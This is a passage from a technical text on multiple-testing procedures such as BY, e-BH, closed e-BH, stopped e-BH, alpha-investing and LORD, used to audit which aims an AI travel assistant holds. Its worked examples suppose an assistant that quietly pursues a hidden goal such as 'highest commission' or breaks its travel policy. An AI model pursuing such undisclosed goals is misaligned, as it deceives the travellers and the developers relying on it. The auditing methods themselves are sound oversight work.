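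The same reasoning gives a bound for longer lists. A p-value between (j − 1)α/K and jα/K can lead to a rejection only if BH rejects at least j hypotheses, so it adds at most 1/j to the false share. If the null is true, an exact p-value falls in each of these intervals with probability α/K. Summing over j shows that each true null adds at most α/K × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) to the FDR. The sum in brackets is the harmonic number of K, about 2.9 for ten hypotheses and 4.3 for forty. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY) divides the level by this number and then applies BH, so it is valid under arbitrary dependence.

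An auditor who has only e-values should not convert them to p-values for use with BY. With ten hypotheses, the conversion would raise the e-BH thresholds from 100/k to about 293/k. The largest e-value in the example is 240, so the auditor would reject no aims instead of six.

The comparison changes if the auditor can compute exact p-values. In an earlier example, four violations in ten bookings gave a p-value of 0.013 and an e-value of 18.4 against the travel policy aim. On a list of ten at α = 0.1, BH would reject this aim if there were at least two rejections in total, BY if there were at least four, and e-BH if there were at least six. BY therefore has the advantage over e-BH here, and it also requires no assumption about dependence.

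### How e-BH performs in simulations

Wang and Ramdas ran two sets of simulations, which differ mainly in whether exact p-values were available. In the first, an investor tries 500 investments one after another, up to 50 times each, to find those that make a profit on average. About a quarter do. The investor moves on as soon as the testing procedure can reject the null of no profit, and each rejection lowers the threshold for later investments, so the results depend on each other in a complicated way. Each p-value in this simulation was the reciprocal of the highest value that the running e-value had reached.

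In 500 runs with α = 0.05, e-BH rejected an average of 74.4 nulls, of which 1.6% were true. BY rejected 70.6, with 0.3% true. BH rejected 77.0, with 2.1% true, but it has no theoretical guarantee in this setting. When the investor could try each investment only ten times, the gap between e-BH and BY was wider, with 47.7 rejections for e-BH and 38.4 for BY.

The second set had 1,000 null hypotheses, 200 of them false. The data for each hypothesis were a single number drawn from a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 if the null was true and −3 if it was false. The p-values were exact and came from the most powerful test. The table gives the average number of rejections over 1,000 runs with α = 0.05. In the boosted versions, the analyst enlarges the e-values by a method explained below, then applies e-BH.

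| Procedure | Rejections, independent data | Of which false | Rejections, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH | 148.7 | 4.1% | 144.8 |
| BY | 78.8 | 0.6% | 76.7 |
| e-BH | 70.6 | 0.4% | 69.1 |
| e-BH, boosted for any dependence | 85.4 | 0.7% | 81.4 |
| e-BH, boosted for positive dependence | 147.6 | 4.0% | 142.5 |

Plain e-BH found fewer than half as many false nulls as BH, and also fewer than BY. The shortfall was greater when false nulls were rarer and the level was stricter. With 1,000 false nulls among 20,000 and α = 0.02, e-BH rejected 16 nulls on average, compared with 103 for BY and 358 for BH.

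BH also kept its false share below 5% when neighbouring results had a correlation of −0.5, a case its theory doesn't cover. The 15% in the two-aim example requires an unusual kind of dependence, so an auditor who uses BH on shared transcripts may often be fine. But the auditor usually can't tell from the transcripts whether the dependence is of that kind, which is the main reason to use a procedure that is valid under arbitrary dependence.

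### Making up for the lost power

In the second set of simulations, e-BH had a false share of 0.4%, while the theory allowed up to 4%. The bound in the proof is loose because it counts every e-value in full, including amounts that don't affect the false share. With six rejections and a threshold of 16.7, for example, an e-value of 240 affects the false share no more than one of 16.7 would, and an e-value of 12 doesn't affect it at all.

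If the auditor knows how an e-value is distributed when the null is true, they can recover some of this loss with Wang and Ramdas's method, called boosting. It multiplies the e-value by a factor, chosen by considering what happens when the product is rounded down to the nearest threshold that e-BH could use, or to zero if it is below all of them. The factor is the largest one that keeps the expected value of the rounded product at or below 1 under the null.

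For the travel policy aim, suppose the auditor decides in advance to look at exactly ten bookings. If the assistant honours the policy at a rate of exactly 90%, it has a 1.1% chance of committing four violations, which gives an e-value of 18.4, and a 0.16% chance of committing five or more, which gives an e-value of at least 165. With ten hypotheses and α = 0.1, these e-values round down to 16.7 and 100, and the e-values for fewer violations round to zero. The expected rounded value is only 0.35.

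The auditor can therefore multiply the e-value by 4.8. Four violations then give an e-value of 88, which rounds down to 50, and the expected rounded value rises to 0.72. A factor of 4.9 would be too large, because three violations would reach the lowest threshold and push the expected value to 1.3. With the boosted e-value, the auditor can reject the aim with a total of two rejections instead of six, which is as good as BH and needs no assumption about dependence. The auditor must keep to the ten bookings, because the calculation relies on the distribution for that number.

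Lee and Ren (2024), in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, go further by also using what is known about the other e-values. Their method has three steps for each hypothesis:

1. Find a summary of the data, called a sufficient statistic, such that anyone who knows it also knows the joint distribution of all the e-values if this hypothesis is true.
2. Draw simulated e-values from that distribution and apply e-BH to each draw, adding the hypothesis to the rejections if it is not among them. This gives a threshold K/(αR) for each draw. Score the draw as K/(αR) if the hypothesis's e-value, multiplied by a factor c, reaches the threshold, and as 0 if it does not. Find the largest c for which the average score is no higher than the average e-value.
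3. Return to the real data and replace the e-value with its score, using this c.

The auditor then applies e-BH to the new e-values. Lee and Ren prove that these e-values are valid, subject to a technical condition on the choice of c, and that the auditor rejects everything plain e-BH would reject and possibly more. In their experiments on normal data, conditional independence and outlier detection, the method increased power in every setting.

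This method is easiest to use when each goal has a complete behaviour model, because the model gives the probability of every possible transcript and therefore the joint distribution of all the e-values. A partial aim such as "honours the travel policy at least 90% of the time" does not specify how the assistant treats the other nine aims, so the auditor does not know the joint distribution. This makes the method harder to apply to partial aims, even though the FDR makes most sense for them.

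### Closed e-BH

Xu and colleagues improve e-BH without any knowledge of distributions. Their method tests sets of hypotheses as well as single ones. For any set S of aims, let A(S) be the average of their e-values. If the assistant has all the aims in S, then A(S) is itself an e-value. The auditor may reject a set of aims, the rejection set, if every non-empty set S on the list satisfies

A(S) ≥ (share of the rejection set that belongs to S) / α.

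Closed e-BH rejects the largest set that passes this test, or one of the largest if there are several.

To see why this controls the FDR, let S be the set of aims the assistant actually has. The false rejections are those in S, and by the condition their share of all rejections is at most αA(S). Since A(S) has an expected value of at most 1, the FDR is at most α. The auditor doesn't know S, so must check the condition for every possible set.

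Every set that plain e-BH rejects passes the test, so closed e-BH never rejects fewer hypotheses. The construction also works with e-values for the sets other than the average. Xu and colleagues call the general result the e-closure principle. A procedure controls the FDR if and only if it has this form for some choice of e-values for the sets.

In the example with ten aims, closed e-BH rejects seven instead of six. There are 1,023 non-empty sets S to check, but seven comparisons are enough, one for each number of rejected aims, from one to seven, that S can contain. For each number, the average e-value is lowest when S contains the rejected aims with the smallest e-values and all three aims that the auditor keeps.

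| Rejected aims in S | Lowest possible average | Required average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 23.1 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 44.8 | 10 |

The auditor can't reject an eighth aim. With eight rejections, the set S with the e-values 2, 0.8 and 0.3 would contain one rejected aim, so its average would need to be at least (1/8)/0.1 = 1.25, but it is only 1.03. For long lists the auditor can use a similar shortcut, and Xu and colleagues provide software in R and Python.

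Their comparison on real data uses cryptocurrency prices from 2015 to 2021, which Wang and Ramdas had collected to test e-BH. The null for each coin is that its price does not grow on average, and the e-value is the amount an investor who started with one dollar would have at the end. Coin prices tend to rise and fall together, so a procedure that allows for arbitrary dependence is appropriate. The table shows the number of coins for which each procedure rejected the null at α = 0.05.

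| Coins | Investment strategy | BY | e-BH | Closed e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 496 | Keep half the money in the coin, adjusting monthly | 15 | 42 | 62 |
| Largest 100 | Keep half the money in the coin, adjusting monthly | 6 | 13 | 29 |
| All 496 | Buy and hold | 11 | 3 | 9 |

Nobody knows which of these coins had positive expected growth, so the table compares the number of rejections but not their accuracy. BY rejected more hypotheses than e-BH with the buy-and-hold strategy. Many coins had soared and then collapsed, which probably favored BY because its p-values used the investment's highest value, while the e-values used its final value.

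Closed e-BH also gives the auditor more freedom after seeing the results, because every set that passes the test is a valid set of rejections and the auditor can choose among them for any reason. If several aims would each pass as the only rejection, the auditor can reject them all together and control the FWER at level α. In the example, an aim passes alone if every set that contains it has an average e-value of at least 10. The aims with e-values of 240, 90 and 41 pass, but the aim with 26 fails because 26, 2, 0.8 and 0.3 have an average of only 7.3. The auditor can therefore report seven rejections with an FDR of at most 10% and single out three with an FWER of at most 10%, whereas Bonferroni's correction gave only one.

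The auditor can choose the level after seeing the data, provided the e-values do not depend on the level. The expected value of the false share divided by the chosen level is then at most 1. This guarantee does not keep the FDR at or below 5% among the audits in which the auditor chose 5%.

Closed e-BH has more power, but it can reject an aim with little or no evidence against it. Suppose the ten e-values had been 19, 17, 15 and so on down to 1. Plain e-BH would reject nothing. Closed e-BH would reject all ten aims, including the one with an e-value of 1, which is what the auditor would have before seeing any data. With ten rejections and α = 0.1, closed e-BH requires every set of s aims to have an average e-value of at least s. The s smallest e-values are the first s odd numbers, which average exactly s, so every set meets this requirement. The FDR is still at most 10%, because the strong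 evidence against the other aims makes up for the lack of evidence against this one. An auditor who uses closed e-BH should therefore publish the individual e-values with the list, so that readers can see which rejections have support of their own.

Statisticians call a procedure admissible if no other procedure with the same guarantee always rejects at least as much and sometimes more. Plain e-BH isn't admissible for ordinary e-values, since closed e-BH improves on it. Xu and colleagues report that Sun and Wang proved in 2026 that closed e-BH is admissible at every level, including versions that use fixed weights in the averages. Sun and Wang also found that when α is large enough, some other procedures that treat the hypotheses alike can reject hypotheses that closed e-BH keeps. But an auditor who doesn't know how the e-values are distributed or related cannot improve on closed e-BH for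 some data without doing worse on other data.

### The danger of closed e-BH for rival goals

Closed e-BH can take full advantage of the weakness of the FDR for rival goals. Suppose the auditor tests forty rivals with α = 0.05. The e-values against 39 of them are one million each, and the e-value against the last, "highest commission", is 0.6. The evidence clearly points to "highest commission", yet closed e-BH rejects all forty goals. (This example and the calculations below are not from the published work, but they use only the definition of closed e-BH.)

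If the auditor rejects all forty, a set of s goals contains a share of s/40 of the rejections, so it needs an average of at least (s/40)/0.05 = s/2. There are three kinds of set to check:

- "Highest commission" alone needs an average of 0.5 and has 0.6.
- "Highest commission" with one or more other goals has an average of at least 500,000 and needs at most 20.
- A set without "highest commission" has an average of one million and needs at most 19.5.

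Every set passes. The guarantee also holds, because if "highest commission" is the assistant's goal, 1 of the 40 rejections is false, or 2.5%. But the auditor has ruled out the only goal that fits the assistant's choices.

An e-value of 0.6 is quite possible here. With the Bayesian bet described earlier, a goal's e-value is its prior probability divided by its posterior probability. If "highest commission" has a prior of 60% and the other goals have been almost eliminated, its posterior is close to 100% and its e-value is about 0.6. With equal priors on all forty goals, its e-value would be about 0.025 and closed e-BH would keep it. That protection would come from the auditor's choice of prior, because controlling the error rate does not provide it.

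Plain e-BH rejects the 39 goals and keeps "highest commission". Because k is at most K, its threshold K/(kα) is never below 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05. At most one rival can be true, so plain e-BH also controls the FWER at 5%. It can be stricter than necessary, because the uncorrected threshold of 20 is enough for rejecting rivals.

Using the fact that the goals are rivals would make matters worse. Xu and colleagues point out that the auditor can skip any set S whose members cannot all be true while every other hypothesis is false. In their example, which compares four quantities in pairs, this raises the number of rejections from one to three. With forty rivals, the auditor only has to check each goal by itself, and can reject all forty if every e-value is at least 0.5. Every e-value is 1 before the assistant has made any choices, so the auditor could already reject the entire list.

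## Checking results while evidence is still coming in

So far the auditor has collected every transcript before computing any rejections. In practice, an auditor might test the travel assistant in batches, recompute the rejections after each batch, and stop when the list of rejections looks long enough or the budget runs out. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives conditions under which stopping this way still controls the false discovery rate.

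In stopped e-BH, the auditor keeps an e-process for each aim and applies e-BH to the current values after every batch. The final result is the set of aims rejected when the auditor stops. The stopping rule may use anything recorded so far, including the rejections, as in "stop once e-BH rejects five aims".

The theorem guarantees that the reported list has an FDR of at most α under any stopping rule, if every e-process is valid for the combined record of all the aims. This holds because an e-process stopped by a permitted rule gives an e-value, and e-BH controls the FDR for any set of e-values. Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2021) had already used this argument in *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* for an analyst who also chooses what to test next. Wang and colleagues show conversely that any procedure that controls the FDR at every stopping time is stopped e-BH applied to some set of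 processes, which need only be valid in the compound sense described earlier.

The bound applies only to the list the auditor reports. If the auditor looks at twenty lists along the way, the chance that at least one contains a false rejection can be much higher than for the final list alone.

### Local and global records

The theorem requires each e-process to be valid for stopping rules that use the combined record of all hypotheses, which Wang and colleagues call the global filtration. An auditor running e-BH on ten goal hypotheses needs this because they look at all ten when deciding whether to stop. The condition is easy to miss because a statistician usually builds an e-process from the record of a single hypothesis, called its local filtration, which makes the e-process valid for stopping rules that use only those data.

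The counterexample uses a fair coin and two records of its tosses. Each record has its own e-process for testing the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The e-process starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 for each heads and by 0.5 for each tails. Each e-process is valid for someone who sees only its record. But the second record runs one toss ahead, so its first entry is the second toss in the first record. After one step, an analyst who sees both records therefore knows the first record's next toss. The analyst continues for one more step if that toss is heads and stops if it is tails.

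| First toss | Second toss | Analyst stops after | First e-process when stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 2 tosses | 2.25 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 toss | 1.5 |
| Tails | Heads | 2 tosses | 0.75 |
| Tails | Tails | 1 toss | 0.5 |

The four rows are equally likely and their average is 1.25, so the stopped value is not an e-value. A similar problem could arise in an audit if two reviewers scored the same bookings, one for the budget and one for the travel policy, and the policy reviewer worked one booking ahead. Bookings that break the policy are often over budget too, so the policy scores would help predict the next budget score.

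The increase in FDR is bounded because Ville's inequality still applies to a local e-process, however the stopping time is chosen. The reciprocal of the stopped value is therefore a p-value, and e-BH is equivalent to applying BH to p-values that may depend on each other in any way. For ten goal hypotheses at α = 0.1, the FDR is at most about 29%, instead of 10%. Wang and colleagues give this kind of bound but no example that reaches it.

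They also give a condition under which the problem does not arise. At each step the auditor presents a prompt and records the responses that bear on the various aims. Given the current prompt, these responses must be independent of all earlier prompts and responses. Responses to the same prompt may depend on each other in any way, and the auditor may choose each prompt based on everything seen so far. If each factor in an e-process also has an expected value of at most 1 for every possible prompt, the product is valid for the global filtration, because the earlier record, including the results for other aims, does not help predict the next factor once the prompt is known.

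### Fresh context and memory

An assistant that starts each test with an empty context should meet this condition, as long as the developer does not change the model during the audit and the auditor resets everything outside the model that could carry information between tests. If the tests share a travel budget, for example, an expensive booking in one test can change the assistant's choices in the next.

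For aims of the form "at least 90% of choices", if the aim is an average over prompts, the auditor has to decide whether to continue before seeing the next prompt. Wang and colleagues allow the auditor to look at the prompt first, but only because their null hypothesis has to hold for every prompt. The assistant described earlier always keeps to the policy on short trips and does so 75% of the time on long ones, with 40% of trips long. It has the aim on average, and the next factor has an expected value of exactly 1 if the auditor draws the trip at random. For a long trip, though, the expected value is 1.67. An auditor who looks at the trip first and continues only if it is long raises the overall expected value to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.67, or about 1.27.

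An assistant that remembers earlier tests can break the condition even if the auditor records everything in the right order. Suppose each test includes a vendor's request for personal data as well as a booking, and the assistant refuses half of these requests at random. After a refusal it always keeps to the policy on the next trip, and after granting a request it does so 80% of the time. Someone who saw only the policy results would find independent choices with an honouring rate of 90%, so the local e-process is valid. But after a granted request, the next factor has an expected value of 0.8 × 5/9 + 0.2 × 5, or about 1.44. An auditor who takes a second test only if the assistant granted the first request gets an average of 1.22. (This example is invented, but it works in the same way as the coin tosses.)

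The auditor can clear the assistant's memory between tests or make the hypothesis stricter. If the aim requires a probability of at least 90% at every choice, given the combined record of all the aims, then each factor has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the assistant remembers, and the e-process is valid for the global filtration. The assistant in the example does not have this stricter aim, because its rate falls to 80% after a granted request, so rejecting the stricter hypothesis would be correct.

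An auditor who can do neither could give each aim a stopping rule that uses only that aim's own record, and apply e-BH once testing has stopped for every aim. Each aim's value when its testing stops is then an e-value, but the auditor can no longer move tests from one aim to another.

### How more data can undo a rejection

In the earlier example of ten aims at α = 0.1, e-BH rejected six, with e-values of 240, 90, 41, 26, 19 and 17. Suppose the auditor runs one more test of the aim with the e-value of 17 and the assistant honours it. The e-value falls to 17 × 5/9, or 9.4. Six e-values no longer exceed the threshold of 16.7, and e-BH now rejects only four aims. The aim with the e-value of 19 also loses its rejection, although there is no new evidence about it.

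Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that a procedure should be "carefree", meaning that it never makes an analyst regret collecting data. In their example with two hypotheses and α = 0.1, e-BH rejects one hypothesis if its e-value is at least 20, or both if each e-value is at least 10. If the e-values go from 15 and 6 to 7 and 15, e-BH rejects nothing at either moment. If the analyst had stopped testing the first hypothesis when its e-value was 15, e-BH would have rejected both.

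Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, prove that e-BH never loses a rejection if the analyst collects no more data on rejected hypotheses. With R rejections, each rejected hypothesis has an e-value of at least K/(αR). If these e-values stay fixed, at least R e-values always meet that threshold, whatever happens to the others. When one transcript bears on several goals, the auditor only needs to stop updating the e-processes of the rejected hypotheses, because an e-process frozen in this way is still an e-process.

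Freezing does not reduce power at the moment of rejection, but it does not help with the two hypotheses above, because e-BH had not yet rejected the one at 15. Freezing also prevents later evidence in favour of a rejected aim from restoring it. An auditor who then sees the assistant honour that aim fifty times in a row should report this alongside the list.

### Why the highest value so far is not safe for e-BH

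An auditor who doesn't want to lose evidence when an e-process later falls could use its running maximum, the highest value it has reached. Ville's inequality still controls false rejections in this case for a single hypothesis, or for rival goals where only one null can be true.

The proof that e-BH controls the FDR relies on expected values. Under the null, the running maximum of an e-process reaches x with probability at most 1/x, but its expected value can still be infinite, so it may not be an e-value. e-BH applied to running maxima may therefore not control the FDR under arbitrary dependence, but it still does if the e-processes are independent, because it is then BH applied to independent p-values.

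Tavyrikov and colleagues show this with two true nulls. At α = 0.1, their example runs as follows:

1. With probability 80%, both e-processes start at 0 and stay there. With probability 20%, both start at 5. The expected starting value is 1.
2. At each step, one of three things happens with equal probability: both values halve, the first doubles while the second halves, or the second doubles while the first halves. The average factor for each e-process is (½ + 2 + ½)/3 = 1.

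Both are therefore valid e-processes for the combined record. The product of their values never exceeds 25, so they can't both be at least 10 at the same time, and ordinary e-BH can reject only when one of them reaches 20. With running maxima, e-BH also rejects if one value reaches 10 and falls back before the other reaches 10. In a million simulated runs at α = 0.1, these extra rejections raised the FDR to about 10.8%, which breaks the guarantee.

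The excess is small, and with two hypotheses the FDR cannot exceed 1.5α, the general limit for BH. But the example shows that e-BH applied to running maxima does not always control the FDR at level α. Closed e-BH also exceeds α here, since it rejects everything that e-BH does. The FWER exceeds α too, because both nulls are true and any rejection is false.

### Adjusters

Tavyrikov and colleagues' remedy is to shrink each running maximum with an adjuster, an increasing function A that turns the maximum back into an e-process. The area under A(x)/x², from x = 1 upwards, must be at most 1. This condition comes from the fact that the probability of a peak of at least x is at most 1/x. In the worst case the probability is exactly 1/x, and the area equals the expected value of the adjusted peak.

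One adjuster is √x − 1, for which the area is 2 − 1 = 1. It converts a peak of 900 to 29. Another, (x − 1 − log x)/(log x)², converts the same peak to about 19 but gives larger values than the first for peaks above roughly 5,000. The adjusted value never falls, so the auditor never loses a rejection by collecting more data. With these adjusted values, e-BH controls the FDR at α.

Adjusters also solve the problem of local records. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Choe and Ramdas that an adjusted running maximum stays valid when the analyst uses more information than the e-process was built for. The bound on the maximum does not depend on what the analyst knows or when they stop. An auditor can therefore use adjusters for an assistant with memory, even if each e-process is valid only for its own aim's record.

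Using √x − 1 greatly weakens the evidence. The square root halves the logarithm of the evidence, and because evidence grows by multiplication, the auditor needs about twice as many choices to reach a given threshold. In the ten-aim example, even the e-value of 240 would become only 14.5, and e-BH would reject nothing.

To measure the effect of adjustment, Tavyrikov and colleagues simulated 200 hypotheses with 2,000 observations each and repeated this 10,000 times. The data came from correlated normal distributions with a mean of 0 under the null and 0.1 otherwise, and each e-process was a likelihood ratio. Unadjusted running maxima kept the FDR below α in these simulations, which the researchers attribute to e-BH being very conservative. The adjusted versions also stayed below α, but with what the researchers call an "appreciable" loss of power. Power falls because adjustment shrinks the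 e-values. By a rough calculation, √x − 1 reduces the typical e-value against a false null after 2,000 observations from about 22,000 to 147.

An auditor who knows the number of aims and the level in advance can use an adjuster that reduces the peaks less. The reciprocal of a running maximum is a p-value, so the auditor can apply the BY procedure. Xu and colleagues showed in 2021 that BY's correction is enough even when the analyst chooses what to test and when to stop. For ten aims at α = 0.1, BY needs k peaks of at least 293/k to make k rejections. The procedure is equivalent to e-BH with an adjuster that converts any peak between 293/k and 293/(k − 1) to 100/k, and the area for this adjuster is exactly 1.

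| Rejections | e-BH threshold | Peak needed with √x − 1 | Peak needed with BY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,201 | 293 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 1,179 | 98 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 312 | 49 |
| 10 | 10 | 121 | 29 |

With BY, an auditor testing an aim that the assistant honours only half the time needs about two more choices than with plain e-BH. BY requires much less evidence than √x − 1 when applied to running maxima, although it was a poor choice for final e-values. If each test starts with a fresh context, freezing the rejected aims needs even less evidence, so an adjuster is mainly worth using when the assistant may remember earlier tests.

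### Choosing which aim to test next

Suppose the assistant lacks one of ten aims but still acts in line with it half the time. At α = 0.1, a single rejection requires an e-value of 100. An auditor who knew which aim was missing could reach that in about nine choices by testing only that aim, while one who tested all ten equally often would need about 90. Under an adaptive rule, the auditor starts by testing every aim and then concentrates on the ones with suspicious results.

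Statisticians call this bandit multiple testing, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Each hypothesis is an arm, and the analyst decides which to pull. The 2021 framework of Xu and colleagues separates the rule for choosing arms from the rule for rejecting hypotheses. The analyst can choose arms in any way that uses only the past, and e-BH controls the FDR as long as the e-processes are valid for the combined record. Under that condition, a poor choice of arms wastes tests but doesn't affect FDR control. With an average aim, the auditor still has to draw the test situations at random.

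One rule computes an upper confidence bound for each hypothesis that e-BH has not yet rejected. The bound is the hypothesis's average result so far plus a margin that shrinks as that hypothesis is tested more. The analyst next tests the hypothesis with the highest bound, which can be high because the average result is high or because the hypothesis has had few tests. A simpler rule always tests the unrejected hypothesis with the largest e-value.

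Xu and colleagues simulated normal data with a mean of 0 for true nulls and 0.5 for false nulls, and measured how long each method took to find at least 95% of the false nulls. They plot the results as ratios and give no overall percentage. With equal sampling, e-BH was faster than BH, though its advantage shrank as the number of hypotheses grew. With upper confidence bounds, the two took similar times, and e-BH was never clearly slower.

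e-BH had its largest speed advantage in a different simulation, where each query gave results for a tenth of the hypotheses, just as one transcript can bear on several goals. One method kept only one result from each query so that it could use a milder correction for p-values. The time it took relative to e-BH grew in proportion to the number of hypotheses. BH with the full correction used every result but was still slower than e-BH.

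Lin and colleagues compare their own allocation rule, e-PS, with other rules. For each unrejected hypothesis, e-PS averages the logarithms of the factors and draws a random number from a normal distribution around that average, with a wider spread for hypotheses with few tests. The analyst then tests the hypothesis with the highest draw. In simulations with 50 hypotheses and 500 trials, e-PS found substantially more false nulls than equal sampling for the same number of tests. It also generally outperformed the rule of testing the hypothesis with the largest e-value, by a margin that grew over time.

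Another experiment tested the rules on text from a language model. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, and the null for each text was that it had none. Each run used 500 texts, drawn from pools in which a fifth were watermarked, and every token read counted against the analyst's budget. Testing the largest e-value worked best at first because it quickly found the obvious cases. Later e-PS did better because it directed more of the reading to watermarked texts that were harder to detect. An auditor with a small budget may therefore do well with the simpler rule, while one who wants to find every missing aim should probably use something like e-PS.

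Even a perfect rule has to test aims that the assistant has (the true nulls), because the analyst cannot know that no false nulls remain without testing the true ones too. Lin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of tests needed to reject all the false nulls with high probability, and the bound includes a term for every true null. The term is larger when the behaviour expected with the aim is close to the behaviour expected without it.

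Adaptive allocation makes some of the audit's other figures harder to interpret. An aim that the assistant honoured in its first three tests may get no more, so failing to reject it is only weak evidence that the assistant reliably honours it. Testing also tends to stop just after a run of violations, so the recorded share of violations for a rejected aim is likely to exceed the assistant's true rate. The auditor should publish the number of tests for each aim and estimate violation rates from a separate set of tests whose size was fixed in advance.

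## New hypotheses arriving one by one: alpha-investing and LORD

An auditor rarely knows at the start every aim worth testing. Suppose a traveller complains about a night spent at an airport, and a colleague suggests testing whether the assistant avoids overnight connections in at least 90% of the bookings where it could. The developer is waiting for an answer, so the auditor runs some new bookings and must reach a decision about this aim before the next suggestion arrives, without knowing how many more will follow. Statisticians call this online testing.

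The auditor can't use e-BH here, because its threshold K/(kα) depends on the length of the list and on e-values that don't exist yet. In the earlier example, e-BH rejected six of ten aims at α = 0.1. If colleagues then propose ten more aims, all with e-values below 10, the thresholds double to 200/k and only the aim with the e-value of 240 still qualifies. The auditor would have to withdraw five rejections that the developer may already have acted on.

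Rival goals still need no correction, however many are proposed, as long as the auditor tests each new one once, using evidence gathered after it was proposed. The difficulty arises with partial aims.

One solution is alpha-spending, in which the auditor chooses levels that add up to α. For example, the levels α/(t(t + 1)) for tests t = 1, 2, 3, … add up to α even if the tests never end. Alpha-spending keeps the FWER at or below α however the tests depend on each other. But at α = 0.1, the levels in this example start at 0.05 and fall to 0.0009 by the tenth test, so later rejections need very strong evidence.

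The procedures below let the auditor recover some of the budget after each rejection. They use p-values, but an auditor with e-values can use the reciprocals, so that a level of 0.025 corresponds to an e-value of 40. (e-LOND, which a later section covers, uses e-values directly.)

### Alpha-investing

Foster and Stine (2008), in *α-investing*, treat the permitted errors as money. The auditor starts with a budget w₀, called alpha-wealth, and takes three steps for each new aim:

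1. Choose a level α_j such that the cost of a failed test, α_j/(1 − α_j), is no more than the current wealth.
2. Gather the evidence and reject the aim if its p-value is at most α_j.
3. After a rejection, add a fixed payout b₀ to the wealth. Otherwise, subtract the cost.

Suppose the auditor starts with wealth of 0.09, receives 0.1 for each rejection and always risks half the current wealth. The first test risks 0.045, which corresponds to a level of 0.045/1.045, or about 0.043. Four goal hypotheses arrive, with p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.40 and 0.02.

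| Test | p-value | Wealth before | Cost if the test fails | Level | Decision | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.043 | reject | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.095 | 0.087 | reject | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.145 | 0.127 | keep | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.145 | 0.0725 | 0.068 | reject | 0.245 |

Alpha-spending would have used levels of 0.05, 0.017, 0.008 and 0.005, and rejected only the first aim.

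The cost α_j/(1 − α_j) may look odd, but it is exactly what the error bound requires. Consider the quantity b₀R − V − W, where R is the number of rejections so far, V the number of false ones and W the current wealth. It starts at −w₀. When the auditor tests an aim that the assistant has, one of two things happens:

- The auditor rejects it, with probability at most α_j. Then b₀R and W both rise by b₀ and V rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 1.
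- The auditor keeps it. Then W falls by the cost, so the quantity rises by α_j/(1 − α_j).

The expected change is at least −α_j + (1 − α_j) × α_j/(1 − α_j) = 0. If the assistant lacks the aim, a rejection leaves the quantity unchanged and a failed test raises it. Its expected value therefore never falls below −w₀. Since W is never negative,

expected V ≤ b₀ × expected R + w₀.

With the numbers above, this means (expected V)/(expected R + 0.9) is at most 0.1. Statisticians call this ratio the modified or marginal FDR (mFDR). If the assistant has every aim, V equals R and the expected number of false rejections is at most 0.1, so the probability of at least one false rejection is at most 10%. Starting with 0.1 instead of 0.09 would raise that bound to 11%.

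### Why the modified FDR is weaker

The mFDR can be low when the FDR is high, because it is a ratio of two averages and the FDR is the average of a ratio. Suppose that in half of all audits the auditor makes one rejection, which is false, and in the other half makes 19 rejections, all correct. The expected number of false rejections is 0.5 and the expected total is 10, so the mFDR is no more than 5%. The FDR is 50%, because in half the audits every rejection is false.

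This can happen when tests succeed or fail together. In *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, Javanmard and Montanari (2016) simulated 3,000 null hypotheses, 300 of them false, with a correlation of 0.9 among the data for the false ones. They used a fixed threshold instead of alpha-investing. One choice of threshold kept the mFDR below 20%, but the FDR was about 60% or more. In most runs, the test rejected few of the false nulls, so false rejections made up much of the total. Occasionally it rejected a great many false nulls at once, and these runs dominated the averages in the mFDR.

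Foster and Stine acknowledge that the mFDR is the weaker criterion, but the bound also holds when the auditor decides to stop based on the results so far. Foster and Stine chose the mFDR because they found FDR control difficult to prove, according to *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020).

### From alpha-investing to LORD

*Generalized Alpha Investing* (Aharoni and Rosset, 2013) lets the auditor choose how much wealth to deduct for a test separately from the test's level α_j. Each test reduces the wealth by φ_j, whatever the result, and a rejection adds ψ_j. The deduction φ_j can't exceed the current wealth, and ψ_j can't exceed either φ_j + b₀ or φ_j/α_j + b₀ − 1. The first limit on ψ_j keeps the expected value of b₀R − V − W from falling when the null is false, and the second does so when the null is true. Alpha-investing is the special case in which φ_j = α_j/(1 − α_j)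 and ψ_j = φ_j + b₀.

Javanmard and Montanari's LORD, short for "Levels based On Recent Discovery", is a simpler special case in which the cost equals the level and the payout is always b₀. The auditor spreads the money over future tests using a fixed sequence of decreasing weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … that sum to 1. In one version the level depends only on the time since the last rejection, while in another every past rejection contributes to it.

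Both versions are monotone, meaning that an additional rejection never lowers the level of a later test. Javanmard and Montanari prove that any monotone generalised rule keeps the FDR at or below α after any fixed number of tests, if the p-values are independent and w₀ + b₀ ≤ α. The condition on w₀ and b₀ makes the payouts smaller than mFDR control would allow. At α = 0.1, an auditor who starts with 0.05 can receive at most 0.05 for each rejection.

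Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, show that only the payout for the first rejection has to be reduced. Their version, LORD++, sets the level of test t at

α_t = γ_t w₀ + γ_{t−τ₁}(α − w₀) + α(γ_{t−τ₂} + γ_{t−τ₃} + …),

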